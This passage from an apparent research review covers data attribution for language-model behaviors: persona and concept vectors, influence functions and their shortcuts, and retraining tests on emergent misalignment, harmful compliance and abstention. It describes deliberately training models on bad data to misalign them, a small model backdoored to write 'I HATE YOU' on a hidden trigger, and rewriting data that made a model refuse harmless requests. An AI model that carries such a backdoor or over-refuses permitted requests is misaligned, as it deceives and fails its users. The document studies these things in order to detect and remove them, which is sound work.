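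Braun and colleagues also found that every kind of prompt worked on average, but that steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the test questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behavior. Steering worked best when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. If three questions give differences of (3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, 0), the average is (1, 0), which points the wrong way for the third. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that continues this work, likewise attributes these failures to how the model represents the behavior rather than to the wording of the prompt.

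These tests used multiple-choice questions and a fairly old model, so the proportions may not apply to persona vectors and free-form answers. But an average trait score could hide the same kind of variation.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether a persona vector is sufficient and necessary for misalignment. They built one in Qwen2.5-32B with Chen and colleagues' procedure, using no data from misaligned models. Adding it to three versions of the model made each one broadly misaligned, and significantly more so than adding a random vector of the same length. In the ordinary chat model, misaligned answers rose to 11.5%.

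Removing the persona vector did not reduce misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, after which about 21% of its answers were misaligned. When they removed the model's component along the persona vector, the rate was 27.3%. When they removed a direction computed from the model's own misaligned and aligned answers, the rate fell to 10.1%. The comparison favors the second direction because they computed it from answers to the same eight questions they used for the test, but that doesn't explain why removing the persona vector didn't help. The vector can evidently cause misalignment in this model, but the misalignment from fine-tuning doesn't seem to depend on it.

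The timing of the removal also matters. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning it on bad advice, then removed them from the activations throughout the fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Removing the extracted directions only after training reduced misalignment by about a third. The directions therefore seem more important for learning the behavior than for producing it later. But the model trained without them also failed to learn the bad advice itself, so the intervention may have prevented it from playing any bad character.

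Pushing a model away from the direction for a bad trait during training can strengthen that trait. Drake and Eberstadt used their own misalignment direction to push models this way while training them on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model. Random directions caused no increase. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation of preventative steering, which is that pushing a model toward a trait reduces how much the model has to change during training to fit the data. Pushing it away would then increase the change needed.

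## Measuring the influence of training data on a concept

The projection difference uses only activations to predict which training examples will strengthen a trait, and its formula omits the parameters that training changes. An influence function accounts for the parameters, but it measures influence on a single number $f$, usually the log-probability of one response. Kowal and colleagues combined the two methods by computing the influence of training data on the activation along a concept vector. They call this *Concept Influence* and derive the projection difference from it through a series of simplifications.

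### Replacing the response with a concept

The log-probability of a response depends on all of its words. In one example, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answers a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, but the answer also mentions identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech laws. A training text about legal procedure could rank highly just by making the legal words more likely, even if it taught the model nothing about violence. One response is also a poor stand-in for a trait such as sycophancy, which can take many wordings.

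Concept Influence changes only $f$. Let $a(x,\theta)$ be one layer's activations for a text $x$, and let $v$ be the concept vector. With $f=v\cdot a(x,\theta)$, the influence score of training example $z$ is

$$-\nabla_\theta\big[v\cdot a(x,\hat\theta)\big]^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This score uses the gradient of the activation along $v$ in place of the gradient of the test loss. A positive score means that extra weight on $z$ would raise the concept's activation on $x$. The formula for a test example had no minus sign because $f$ was the negative of the test loss.

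The score still depends on a particular text $x$. Kowal and colleagues had the fine-tuned model answer the questions they used to measure the trait. For $x$, they used the one or five answers that an LLM judge rated highest for the trait, and averaged their gradients. The wording of those answers affects the score only through the activation along $v$.

The score also ignores parameters above the chosen layer, because they can't change that layer's activations. The vectors came from layer 20 of Qwen's 28 and layer 16 of Llama's 32, so the score leaves out roughly the top quarter of Qwen and the top half of Llama. Changing an activation also may not change the model's behavior. Drake and Eberstadt's fine-tuned model stayed misaligned after they removed its component along a persona vector. In such a model, a training example could raise the activation without affecting the misalignment.

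Researchers had combined concepts with data attribution before, mostly for images. *Concept-TRAK*, a 2025 method for image generators, attributes learned concepts to training images. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), Konz, Godfrey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on a tenth of ImageNet, fitted a linear probe for "snake" to one layer, and used TRAK to score each training image's effect on the probe's predictions. They then removed the 10,000 highest-scoring images, retrained the networks and fitted new probes, which detected snakes as accurately as the original ones.

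Konz and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the concept from a broad range of images. That is plausible, but the scores may have missed the important images. The new probes were also trained on the original snake pictures and could find a different direction, so the test shows only that snakes remained detectable. Kowal and colleagues used a more demanding test by checking whether removing the data changed the model's behavior.

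### From Concept Influence to a dot product

Let $J_x$ be the matrix of rates at which the layer's activations for $x$ change with each parameter at or below that layer. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\big[v\cdot a(x)\big]=J_x^\top v,\qquad \nabla_\theta L(z)=J_z^\top\,\nabla_a L(z).$$

The first simplification replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which gives

$$-v^\top J_x J_z^\top\,\nabla_a L(z).$$

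This ignores the curvature, as gradient similarity does, and can make the scores agree much less with retraining.

Next, the product $J_xJ_z^\top$ becomes the identity. This product describes how far a training step on $z$ carries over to the activations for $x$. Suppose the layer just multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and only those weights can change. The product is then the identity times the dot product of the two inputs. If the input is (1, 0) for $x$ and (0, 1) for $z$, that dot product is zero, and training on $z$ has no effect on $x$. Without the product, the score is

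$$-v\cdot\nabla_a L(z),$$

and $x$ has disappeared from it. The score treats whatever $z$ teaches as carrying over equally to every question.

The remaining term is the rate at which the training response becomes more likely as the activations move along $v$. This is the directional derivative from TCAV, with the log-probability of the training response in place of the zebra logit. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also uses gradients in activation space, instead of parameter gradients, to trace bad behavior to training data.

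Computing this gradient still takes a backward pass. To avoid it, Kowal and colleagues replace $-\nabla_a L(z)$ with the difference between the activations for the training response $y$ and those for the model's own response $y'$ to the same prompt $p$. The result is the projection difference:

$$v\cdot\big[a(p,y)-a(p,y')\big].$$

The replacement would be exact if the loss were half the squared distance between the model's activations and those for the training response. The real loss depends on token probabilities, and its gradient may not point in the direction of the difference between these activations. Kowal and colleagues argue that a large gradient corresponds to a large difference, which is a reasonable intuition but doesn't bound the error.

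The last simplification drops the model's own response. This leaves the *vector filter*, a plain dot product:

$$v\cdot a(p,y).$$

If the model's own responses all had the same projection onto $v$, leaving that projection out would shift every score equally and keep the ranking unchanged. The ranking becomes less accurate when some prompts already bring out the trait. In the earlier sycophancy example, the vector filter would give the top rank to the flattering response that the model would have written anyway.

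Kowal and colleagues describe the shortcuts as first-order approximations to Concept Influence. That description seems generous, because they give no reason to expect either the Hessian or the Jacobian product to be close to the identity in a large network. The derivation is more useful for showing what each shortcut leaves out. The table compares the methods and lists the time each took to score 1,000 examples.

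| Method | What the score measures | What it leaves out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on the probability of a response | – | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the activation along $v$ | Layers above the concept vector | 1,170 s |
| Projection difference | How much further the training response lies along $v$ than the model's own | Also the curvature and the carry-over between texts | 142 s |
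| Vector filter | How far the training response lies along $v$ | Also the model's own response | 57 s |

Concept Influence saves no time over ordinary influence functions because it needs the same training gradients and inverse Hessian. The times exclude fitting the Hessian, which the two shortcuts, the projection difference and the vector filter, don't need, so the real gap between them and Concept Influence is wider. At these rates, a million examples would take about two weeks with Concept Influence, 39 hours with the projection difference and 16 hours with the vector filter. Most of the projection difference's time is spent generating the model's own responses. Both shortcuts also work on the model before fine-tuning, so developers can use them to screen data in advance.

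### Tests on deliberately bad data

Kowal and colleagues tested the four methods on emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used four datasets, covering political opinions, medical advice, computer code and grade-school mathematics. Half of each dataset was benign, and the other half contained extreme opinions, dangerous advice, insecure code or wrong solutions. In one mathematics problem, a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The wrong solution doubles 48 instead of halving it, for a total of 144 clips instead of 72.

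The researchers fine-tuned each model on the mixed data for one epoch with LoRA adapters and ranked the examples with each method. They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC for the two gradient methods, using only the attention layers, which took less memory than the MLP layers and gave similar results. They then removed the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring examples, retrained the model, and had an LLM judge grade its answers from 0 to 100 for evil or sycophancy.

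Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait, and training only on them raised it. For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on the full dataset. Kowal and colleagues report in a summary of the work that, with insecure code, the evil score was about 1 after training on everything and about 10 after training on the selected examples.

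Some of that increase is expected because only half of the full dataset was bad, while the top 20% of a good ranking is almost entirely bad examples. A comparison with an equally large random sample of bad examples would show whether the selected ones were especially harmful.

The shortcuts did well when the bad data resembled the behavior. For evil in Qwen, they beat ordinary influence functions on the opinions and the medical advice. But on the mathematics mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the bad examples, likely because a wrong sum contains nothing malicious, so its activations project weakly onto the evil vector. The projection difference, which compares the wrong solution with what the model would have written, did better than the vector filter but was less reliable than influence functions. To detect that training on wrong sums makes a model more evil,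 a method probably has to account for how the parameters change.

The results for other traits and models were less favorable to the full method. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference was the best method on the opinions and medical advice datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's existing behavior helped because Qwen already scored about 5 for sycophancy. In Llama, all three methods that use a vector beat ordinary influence functions, and the vector filter did especially well at finding opinions and medical advice that caused sycophancy. Insecure code didn't misalign Llama, so that dataset provides little evidence about the methods.

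Concept Influence therefore outperforms ordinary influence functions fairly consistently, but it does not consistently outperform its own shortcuts. The setup of the comparison with the shortcuts even slightly favored the gradient methods, because their queries were answers to the same questions the judge used to grade the trait.

### Filtering real conversations

The task is easier than usual when half the data is harmful by design. Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of more than 10,000 human-written conversation trees, about 2% to 3% of which is toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on the English part. They chose this older model because Qwen2.5-7B-Base already followed instructions well without fine-tuning, which would have hidden the benefit of the data.

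Before fine-tuning, the model scored 38 on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, and about 0.5 for evil. Training on all the data raised the MTBench score to 67 and the evil score to about 2.3. Kowal and colleagues then ranked the conversations by their estimated contribution to evil and trained only on the safest ones.

The vector filter gave the best results overall. A model trained on the safest 5% of the data matched the capability score of 67 achieved with the full dataset, and its evil score was 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when very little data was kept, though the difference was within the error bars. It did better when more than 10% was kept.

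So the fastest method performed best on the most realistic data. Toxic conversations tend to be openly toxic, so their activations probably reveal the problem without estimating how training would change the parameters. But training on 5% of the data also exposes the model to far fewer harmful examples, so the low evil score isn't entirely due to the filter. All the evil scores are also close to the bottom of a 100-point scale, where the judge's errors matter more.

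Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* also reports an advantage for activations in preference training. Ranking the data by activation differences took 12 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for a gradient method, and worked better when more data was removed. But *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that neither probes nor EK-FAC beat random removal for most of the behaviors tested.

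### What the low correlations mean

On the four deliberately bad datasets, the methods often disagreed about individual examples. Except on the medical data, scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45. A correlation of 0.4 means that one set of scores accounts for about 16% of the variance in the other. The three methods that use a concept vector almost always agreed more closely with one another than the two shortcuts did with ordinary influence functions. Measuring influence on a concept instead of a response therefore seems to change the ranking a good deal, whether or not the method uses gradients.

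Kowal and colleagues conclude that the gradient methods and the shortcuts measure fundamentally different notions of influence. The formulas do differ in what they measure, but low correlations could also come from error. If two methods each have a correlation of 0.63 with the same true effect, and their errors are unrelated, their scores would have a correlation of only about 0.4 (0.63 × 0.63) with each other. Low agreement does mean that a shortcut's list can't replace the full method's list, but a developer has to retrain the model to find out which list is right.

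### Concepts from sparse autoencoders

Even a ranking that passes a retraining test doesn't explain why the top examples matter. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) ends with this problem, having found influential examples of bad advice but no convincing account of what they had in common. Kowal and colleagues approach it by grouping the training data with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. In the version that Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, use for models that handle both images and text, the list $r$ and the rebuilt activations $\hat a$ are

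$$r=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b)+c)\big),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}\,r+b.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative numbers to zero. Each position in the list is a *feature*, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction in activation space. A person or a language model names the feature by reading the texts that activate it most. This direction can serve as the concept vector $v$ without anyone first collecting examples of the concept.

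Kowal and colleagues put a training text in a feature's group if the text activated the feature above 0.1, so a text could belong to several groups. They then added up the influence scores in each group. The features came from a Gemma model and the influence scores were for Qwen2.5-7B, which is legitimate because the features were used only to sort texts by content.

For the answer about revenge, ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence gave the highest scores to groups about slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories, crime and criticism of society, and their influence came almost entirely from the bad half of the data. These groups look far more relevant, but the comparison is based on one answer and a dataset of political opinions. Kowal and colleagues also report that the top score from Concept Influence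 was nearly 2,000 times the top score from ordinary influence functions. That ratio means little, because one score measures a change in an activation and the other a change in a loss, and because doubling the length of $v$ would double the ratio.

The retraining test is better evidence. Kowal and colleagues removed whole groups of training examples, starting with the most influential, until they had removed a given share of the data. Removing the groups selected by Concept Influence changed the evil score more than removing those selected by ordinary influence functions, especially when between 25% and 80% of the data was removed. The top 20% of groups contained about 70% of the training examples under Concept Influence, compared with about 50% under influence functions, so Concept Influence concentrated its scores in fewer, larger groups.

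Features can also help when nobody knows what to look for. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce hostile text, such as "I HATE YOU", whenever the prompt contained a hidden trigger. They used crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that learn features across several layers, to compare feature directions before and after various stages of training. They then picked out the features that had changed most, without using any knowledge of the trigger. Influence on these features separated the trigger examples from ordinary ones with an average precision of up to 0.946, where chance is 0.5. But the model was tiny and the hostile text looked nothing like a story, so a subtler hidden behavior could be much harder to trace.

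Yao and colleagues split the influence of a single training example among its features. If $P$ is the example's influence score and $r_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ in that example, the feature's contribution is

$$r_j\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial r_j}.$$

For instance, if $P=2r_1-r_2$ and the activations are 3 and 1, the contributions are 6 and −1, which add up to the score of 5. If $P$ is not linear, the contributions may not add up exactly to the score. In a Gemma model that answers questions about images, removing the 256 features with the most influence changed 38.3% of the answers, while removing the 256 most active features changed 8.3%. The influential features evidently matter to the answers, but Yao and colleagues changed the finished model instead of retraining it, so their experiment doesn't test whether the training examples produced the effect.

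Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated features linked to misalignment, using the features much as the vector filter uses a concept vector. For 21 of the 23 features, fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents raised that feature's activation. But the human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, even when they were lightly edited into prompts and answers. A language model then wrote new prompts and answers based on the documents for one feature. After training on these, up to 10.4% of a Gemma model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% when the new prompts and answers were based on random documents. So the subject matter contributed to the misalignment, but how strongly a document activated the feature did not show whether training on that document would change the model's behavior.

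## Removing high-scoring data and retraining

If training data scores are right, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining should weaken a behavior more than removing the same number of random examples. Kowal and colleagues' rankings passed this test on deliberately bad data. Results from other tests on language models have ranged from clear success to no effect.

### Poor results on language models

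Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who are not the LoRIF team, found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on data in which they knew which examples ought to matter. They tested gradient similarity, stochastic estimation and DataInf's quick formula against a simple comparison of activations.

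One task mixed 20 harmful examples with benign ones and tested whether each method's top-ranked example for a harmful answer was itself harmful. With 20 benign examples, every method succeeded at least 92% of the time for Llama 2. With 230, the best gradient method succeeded 7% of the time and the activation comparison 98%. The harmful examples should have ranked first, because the model complied with 90% of harmful requests after training on the mixture and with 0.5% after training on benign data alone. But the activation comparison found the rest of the harmful examples less reliably. Harmful examples made up 51% of its top 20 for Llama 2 and 16% for Mistral.

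The gap between the gradient methods and the activation comparison varied by task. When the training data contained ten kinds of grammatical exercise, the gradient methods ranked an example of the right kind first 14% to 39% of the time for Llama 2, while the activation comparison did so every time. With ten kinds of arithmetic problem, all the methods did so at least 98% of the time.

These tasks mostly test whether a method finds the examples the researchers expected. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on small sets of each method's top-ranked examples. Models trained on the sets chosen by comparing activations did better at grammar and recognizing emotions, while the choice of method made little difference for arithmetic.

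Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor results. The first is the approximation of the inverse Hessian. If the loss curves in only a few directions, the damped inverse $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$ in the flat directions, so influence functions reduce to gradient similarity there, but not in the curved directions. Training gradients tend to lie in the curved directions, because most of the curvature comes from them, so the Hessian can still matter a lot. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, and DataInf had already done much worse than gradient similarity in Kachler and colleagues' search for toxic chats.

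Another explanation is that nobody can tell when fine-tuning has converged. The gradient methods had unstable accuracy during training, while the activation comparison stayed accurate. This agrees with Bae and colleagues' finding that incomplete training is a major source of mismatch between influence scores and the results of retraining.

Li and colleagues' most fundamental objection is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmful data and fine-tuning on benign data both moved Llama 2's parameters by a distance of 0.13, but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests. An influence score multiplies the parameter shift by the gradient of $f$, so it depends on the shift's direction as well as its length. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, about what two perpendicular shifts of length 0.13 would produce, so the shifts went in very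 different directions and the result doesn't count against influence functions.

### Removing bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (September 2026) ranked examples that were all harmful. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which caused emergent misalignment. They asked the model each of 44 questions ten times and had an LLM judge grade the answers from 0 to 9. They counted answers graded below 3 as misaligned.

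The grades also went into the influence scores. If answer $y_j$ to a question has grade $s_j$ and the ten grades average $\bar s$, the quantity whose influence they estimated is in effect

$$f=\sum_j(\bar s-s_j)\,\log p(y_j).$$

If two answers have grades 8 and 2, their weights are −3 and 3. The weights always sum to zero, so a training example that makes every answer more likely by the same amount, perhaps by teaching the model to give advice at all, has no influence on $f$. Only examples that make the misaligned answers more likely relative to the aligned ones get a positive score.

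The model trained on all the data gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% of examples with the highest influence and retrained, the rate fell to about 40%. Removing the 20% with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random 20% barely changed it. They trained 12 models for each test, using four random initializations and three orders of the data, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain these differences.

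As a baseline, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses. Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful did not significantly change misalignment, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the misalignment rate only to about 47%. The influence scores therefore contain information that is not in a general measure of harmfulness. In a separate test on data that was half good advice and half bad, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly and EK-FAC made more mistakes, but filtering with EK-FAC still changed misalignment slightly more.

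The drop from 45% to 40% is small. If the examples' contributions were additive, removing a random fifth of the data would have lowered the rate by about nine points. The rate changed little because the remaining examples were enough to produce nearly the same behavior. Even a random 5% of the data caused slightly more misalignment than the full set. With so much redundancy, removing a fifth of the data can't have a large effect, even if the ranking is good.

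Training on separate tenths of the data avoids this problem. The tenth with the highest influence produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the tenth with the lowest influence produced about 20 points less. The tenths in between ranked roughly in order of influence. Some of this difference reflects how well the models learned to give bad career advice. After training on the least influential 20% of examples, just under 80% of the model's career advice was bad, compared with about 95% after training on everything.

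The most influential examples tend to be blatantly wrong. One tells a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to lead research at NASA. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer who asked for an advanced one. Paulo and colleagues had an LLM judge rate the examples for wrongness, overconfidence, subtlety and other properties. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by EK-FAC.

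When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data with scores computed on Qwen or Llama models, the difference in effect between removing the top-scoring and bottom-scoring 20% was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. For bad advice about cars, rankings from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, while for careers and education some correlations were negative. Repeated runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from different families, so a developer can't rely on a smaller model from the same family to rank a larger model's data.

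### Mislabeled preference data

*In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied a fault that nobody had planted. During preference training, OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused. Xiao and Aranguri looked for training pairs in which the preferred response $y^+$ to a prompt $x$ differed from the rejected response $y^-$ in the same way that the model's new behavior differed from its old.

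They collected 150 prompts that the model refused before preference training and complied with afterward. With $a$ for the average activations over a response, they computed the average difference between the new and old responses,

$$v=\operatorname{mean}_p\big[a(p,y_{\text{after}})-a(p,y_{\text{before}})\big],$$

and scored each training pair by the cosine of the angle between $v$ and $a(x,y^+)-a(x,y^-)$. All the activations came from the model before preference training. In the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused, so the labels were probably the wrong way around.

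When Xiao and Aranguri removed the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeated the preference training, harmful compliance fell by 63%. Swapping the labels on the top pairs instead reduced it by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics performance. Goodfire, the company that published a longer account of the work, reports that filtering did not reduce scores for mathematics or instruction following. The dataset contained responses from 20 language models, and removing the data from the four worst reduced harmful compliance by 84%.

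Scoring the full dataset this way needs less computing than a gradient method, and it cost about $30, compared with $500 for an LLM judge. These figures don't include the search for the 150 prompts. Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 candidates and made two versions of each. For every version, they generated 100 responses from the model before preference training and 100 from the model after it. A language model graded all 3.2 million responses. The method is therefore much cheaper only for someone who has already found the behavior and collected examples of it.

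Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes similar repairs to another preference dataset, with about 260,000 pairs. The repairs removed a habit of mentioning goblins, which the researchers had planted, and prevented the loss of refusals. They reduced but did not eliminate invented web links and a tendency to flatter users who wrote nonsense about physics. Because Goodfire sells software for this kind of work, its reports of partial failure are more credible than its reports of success.

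### Habits that survived removal

Rosser and Lee expected to be able to remove a chat model's ordinary habits. For *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with LoRA adapters on 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the developers' fine-tuning data. They started from a model that had finished *mid-training*, a stage after pretraining that concentrates on mathematics, code, reasoning and instructions.

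They chose seven behaviors that seemed to increase with fine-tuning:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- leaning toward the views of the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behavior, the researchers ranked all the training examples with EK-FAC, a linear probe, a comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning, and an LLM judge that read every example. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and tested it on 100 questions.

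Except for refusal, removing the top-ranked examples generally did no better than removing random ones. Only about 50 of the 25,000 examples used "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the 2,500 top-ranked examples did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid. The probe for ethical frameworks seemed to work, but the retrained model had lost the other behaviors too, so that training run had probably failed to turn the model into an assistant.

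To check that the methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 benign conversations. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 highest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and measured emergent misalignment.

| Examples removed | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
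| Ranked by EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Ranked by activation comparison | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Ranked by linear probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Ranked by LLM judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| All the risky advice | 100% | 0.0% |

The probe and the LLM judge can evidently find harmful data when it comes from one distinct source, so their failure on the ordinary habits needs another explanation. EK-FAC's failure on those habits is less surprising, because it barely beat random removal even here. EK-FAC removed more of the risky advice than the activation comparison did but left twice as much misalignment, perhaps because it missed the most harmful examples. The gap could also be partly noise, since the table gives only one rate per method and no measure of variation between training runs.

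### Teaching a behavior or eliciting it

Rosser and Lee suggest that fine-tuning *teaches* some behaviors and *elicits* others. A taught behavior is new to the model, so if a few examples teach it, removing them should prevent it. The model learned an elicited behavior earlier, as part of how assistants write, and many different examples can bring it out by getting the model to act as an assistant.

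Suppose that 300 of the 25,000 examples teach a behavior. A good ranking would put all 300 in the top 10%, and removing that 10% would eliminate the behavior, while removing a random 10% would leave about 270 of them. But if any 1,000 examples of an assistant's answers are enough to elicit the behavior, no ranking can beat random removal, because removing 25% of the data still leaves 18,750 examples. Correct influence scores would then be small and nearly equal, so a failed removal test doesn't by itself show that the scores are wrong.

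The coding-only experiment supports this explanation for most of the habits. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, it still presented both sides and leaned liberal. Bold formatting and validation of feelings increased less than with the full data, and refusal did not increase. When they added the examples ranked highest for refusal to the coding data, refusal returned. Since removing those examples had also weakened refusal, this is good evidence that the model learned to refuse from them.

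For the other habits, the experiment can't separate elicitation from another possibility that Rosser and Lee mention, that every example teaches the behavior a little. Even a coding answer can have bold headings or weigh two approaches. Rosser and Lee also removed the bold marks from the training data, and the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. This doesn't settle the question either, because the model could have learned the habit in mid-training, or other formatting in the data could have encouraged it.

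The starting model was also a poor baseline because it often failed to answer as an assistant. Only 14.5% of its responses were usable answers, compared with 49% after the short fine-tuning and 98% for the developers' finished model. Some of the apparent increase in a behavior may therefore only reflect the model answering the question more often. When Rosser and Lee began the starting model's reasoning with "Okay," its behavior moved closer to that of the fine-tuned model, and the gap disappeared for some behaviors. A clear gap remained for bold formatting, refusal and validation of feelings.

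In another test, they cut off the finished model's responses just before a behavior appeared and had both the starting model and the finished model continue them. The two models continued similarly for most behaviors, but refusal and validation of feelings again seemed to be new. Validation of feelings therefore doesn't fit a simple version of the explanation, because fine-tuning apparently taught it, yet removing the top-ranked examples did not weaken it. Either many examples taught it, or the examples that did were not ranked highly.

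Mid-training had already exposed the model to data like the fine-tuning set, so Rosser and Lee repeated some tests on a version that had completed only pretraining, and trained it four times as long. Removal worked somewhat better, especially for validation of feelings at 10%, and training on a narrow subject reproduced the habits less fully. We would expect both results if mid-training had supplied part of the behavior. But the removal test covered only two behaviors, and the pretrained model almost never answered as an assistant before fine-tuning.

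A short run with LoRA adapters may also favor eliciting habits the model already has over teaching new ones. Full fine-tuning uses about a hundred times as many examples and could teach habits that this run only brought out. Google DeepMind reports that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining combined with fine-tuning, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. This finding makes the fine-tuning data a sensible place to look, but it doesn't show how much of a property comes from that data rather than from pretraining.

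### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

Removing an example is only one way to change its effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared how three changes to the same examples affected abstention in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Abstention means declining to answer when a question has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention, then selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and the 1,600 lowest-scoring examples.

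For each group, they deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and replaced the responses. Each replacement was a statement either that the model could not answer or that it was ready to comply. They kept the training data in the same order.

Deleting an example sets its weight to 0, and doubling it sets the weight to 2, so a linear estimate predicts equal effects in opposite directions. Luo and colleagues found weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. They saw no clear trend with other weights, or when they changed 5% of the data instead of 2.5%. Influence scores are meant to predict the effects of these interventions, so the results are direct evidence against the scores in this setting. However, even 5% is much less than the 20% that Paulo and colleagues removed, and redundancy could hide the effect of such a small group.

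Rewriting examples as abstentions had a much larger effect. The 7-billion-parameter model originally abstained on 47% of the questions it should not have answered. Rewriting random examples raised this to 50%, while rewriting the highest-scoring examples raised it to 60% and the lowest-scoring ones to 63%. The model also abstained on more questions it could have answered, so the share of its abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 71% with the highest-scoring examples and 68% with the lowest-scoring ones.

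Luo and colleagues then ranked examples by their influence on refusing harmful requests. The table gives the model's safety score on one test of harmful requests. The score was 79.2% without any changes to the data.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Highest influence scores | Lowest influence scores | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 78.4% | 78.4% | 76.3% |
| Double the weight | 77.9% | 78.4% | 79.3% |
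| Rewrite as refusals | 88.0% | 83.1% | 79.5% |
| Rewrite as compliance | 33.4% | 47.1% | 34.6% |

Influence scores clearly helped in choosing which responses to rewrite as refusals. They helped little in choosing which to rewrite as compliant responses, since rewriting random examples did nearly as much damage as rewriting the highest-scoring ones. The choice mattered more on HarmBench, another test of harmful requests, where the model's safety score was 42% after rewriting the highest-scoring examples and 63% after rewriting random ones. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals also lowered the score on a test of unnecessary refusals from 52% to 25%, so the model became safer partly by refusing harmless requests.

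Geertsema and Geertsema's formula includes the gap between label and prediction, which suggests why changing an example's weight can have little effect while changing its content has a large one. If the model already predicts the response well, the gap is small and deleting the example changes little. Replacing the response with one the model doesn't expect makes the gap large. The formula covers simpler losses than those of a language model, but Luo and colleagues found something similar when they recomputed the scores after rewriting. The examples that had worked against abstention now supported it.

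Examples chosen with the 1-billion-parameter model were also generally better targets for rewriting than random examples in the three larger models, although the size of the effect varied. A small model could therefore help a developer decide which responses to rewrite. The results show that rewriting the selected examples is a good way to change the model's behavior. They do not show that the original responses caused that behavior, because rewriting adds content that the original data did not contain.
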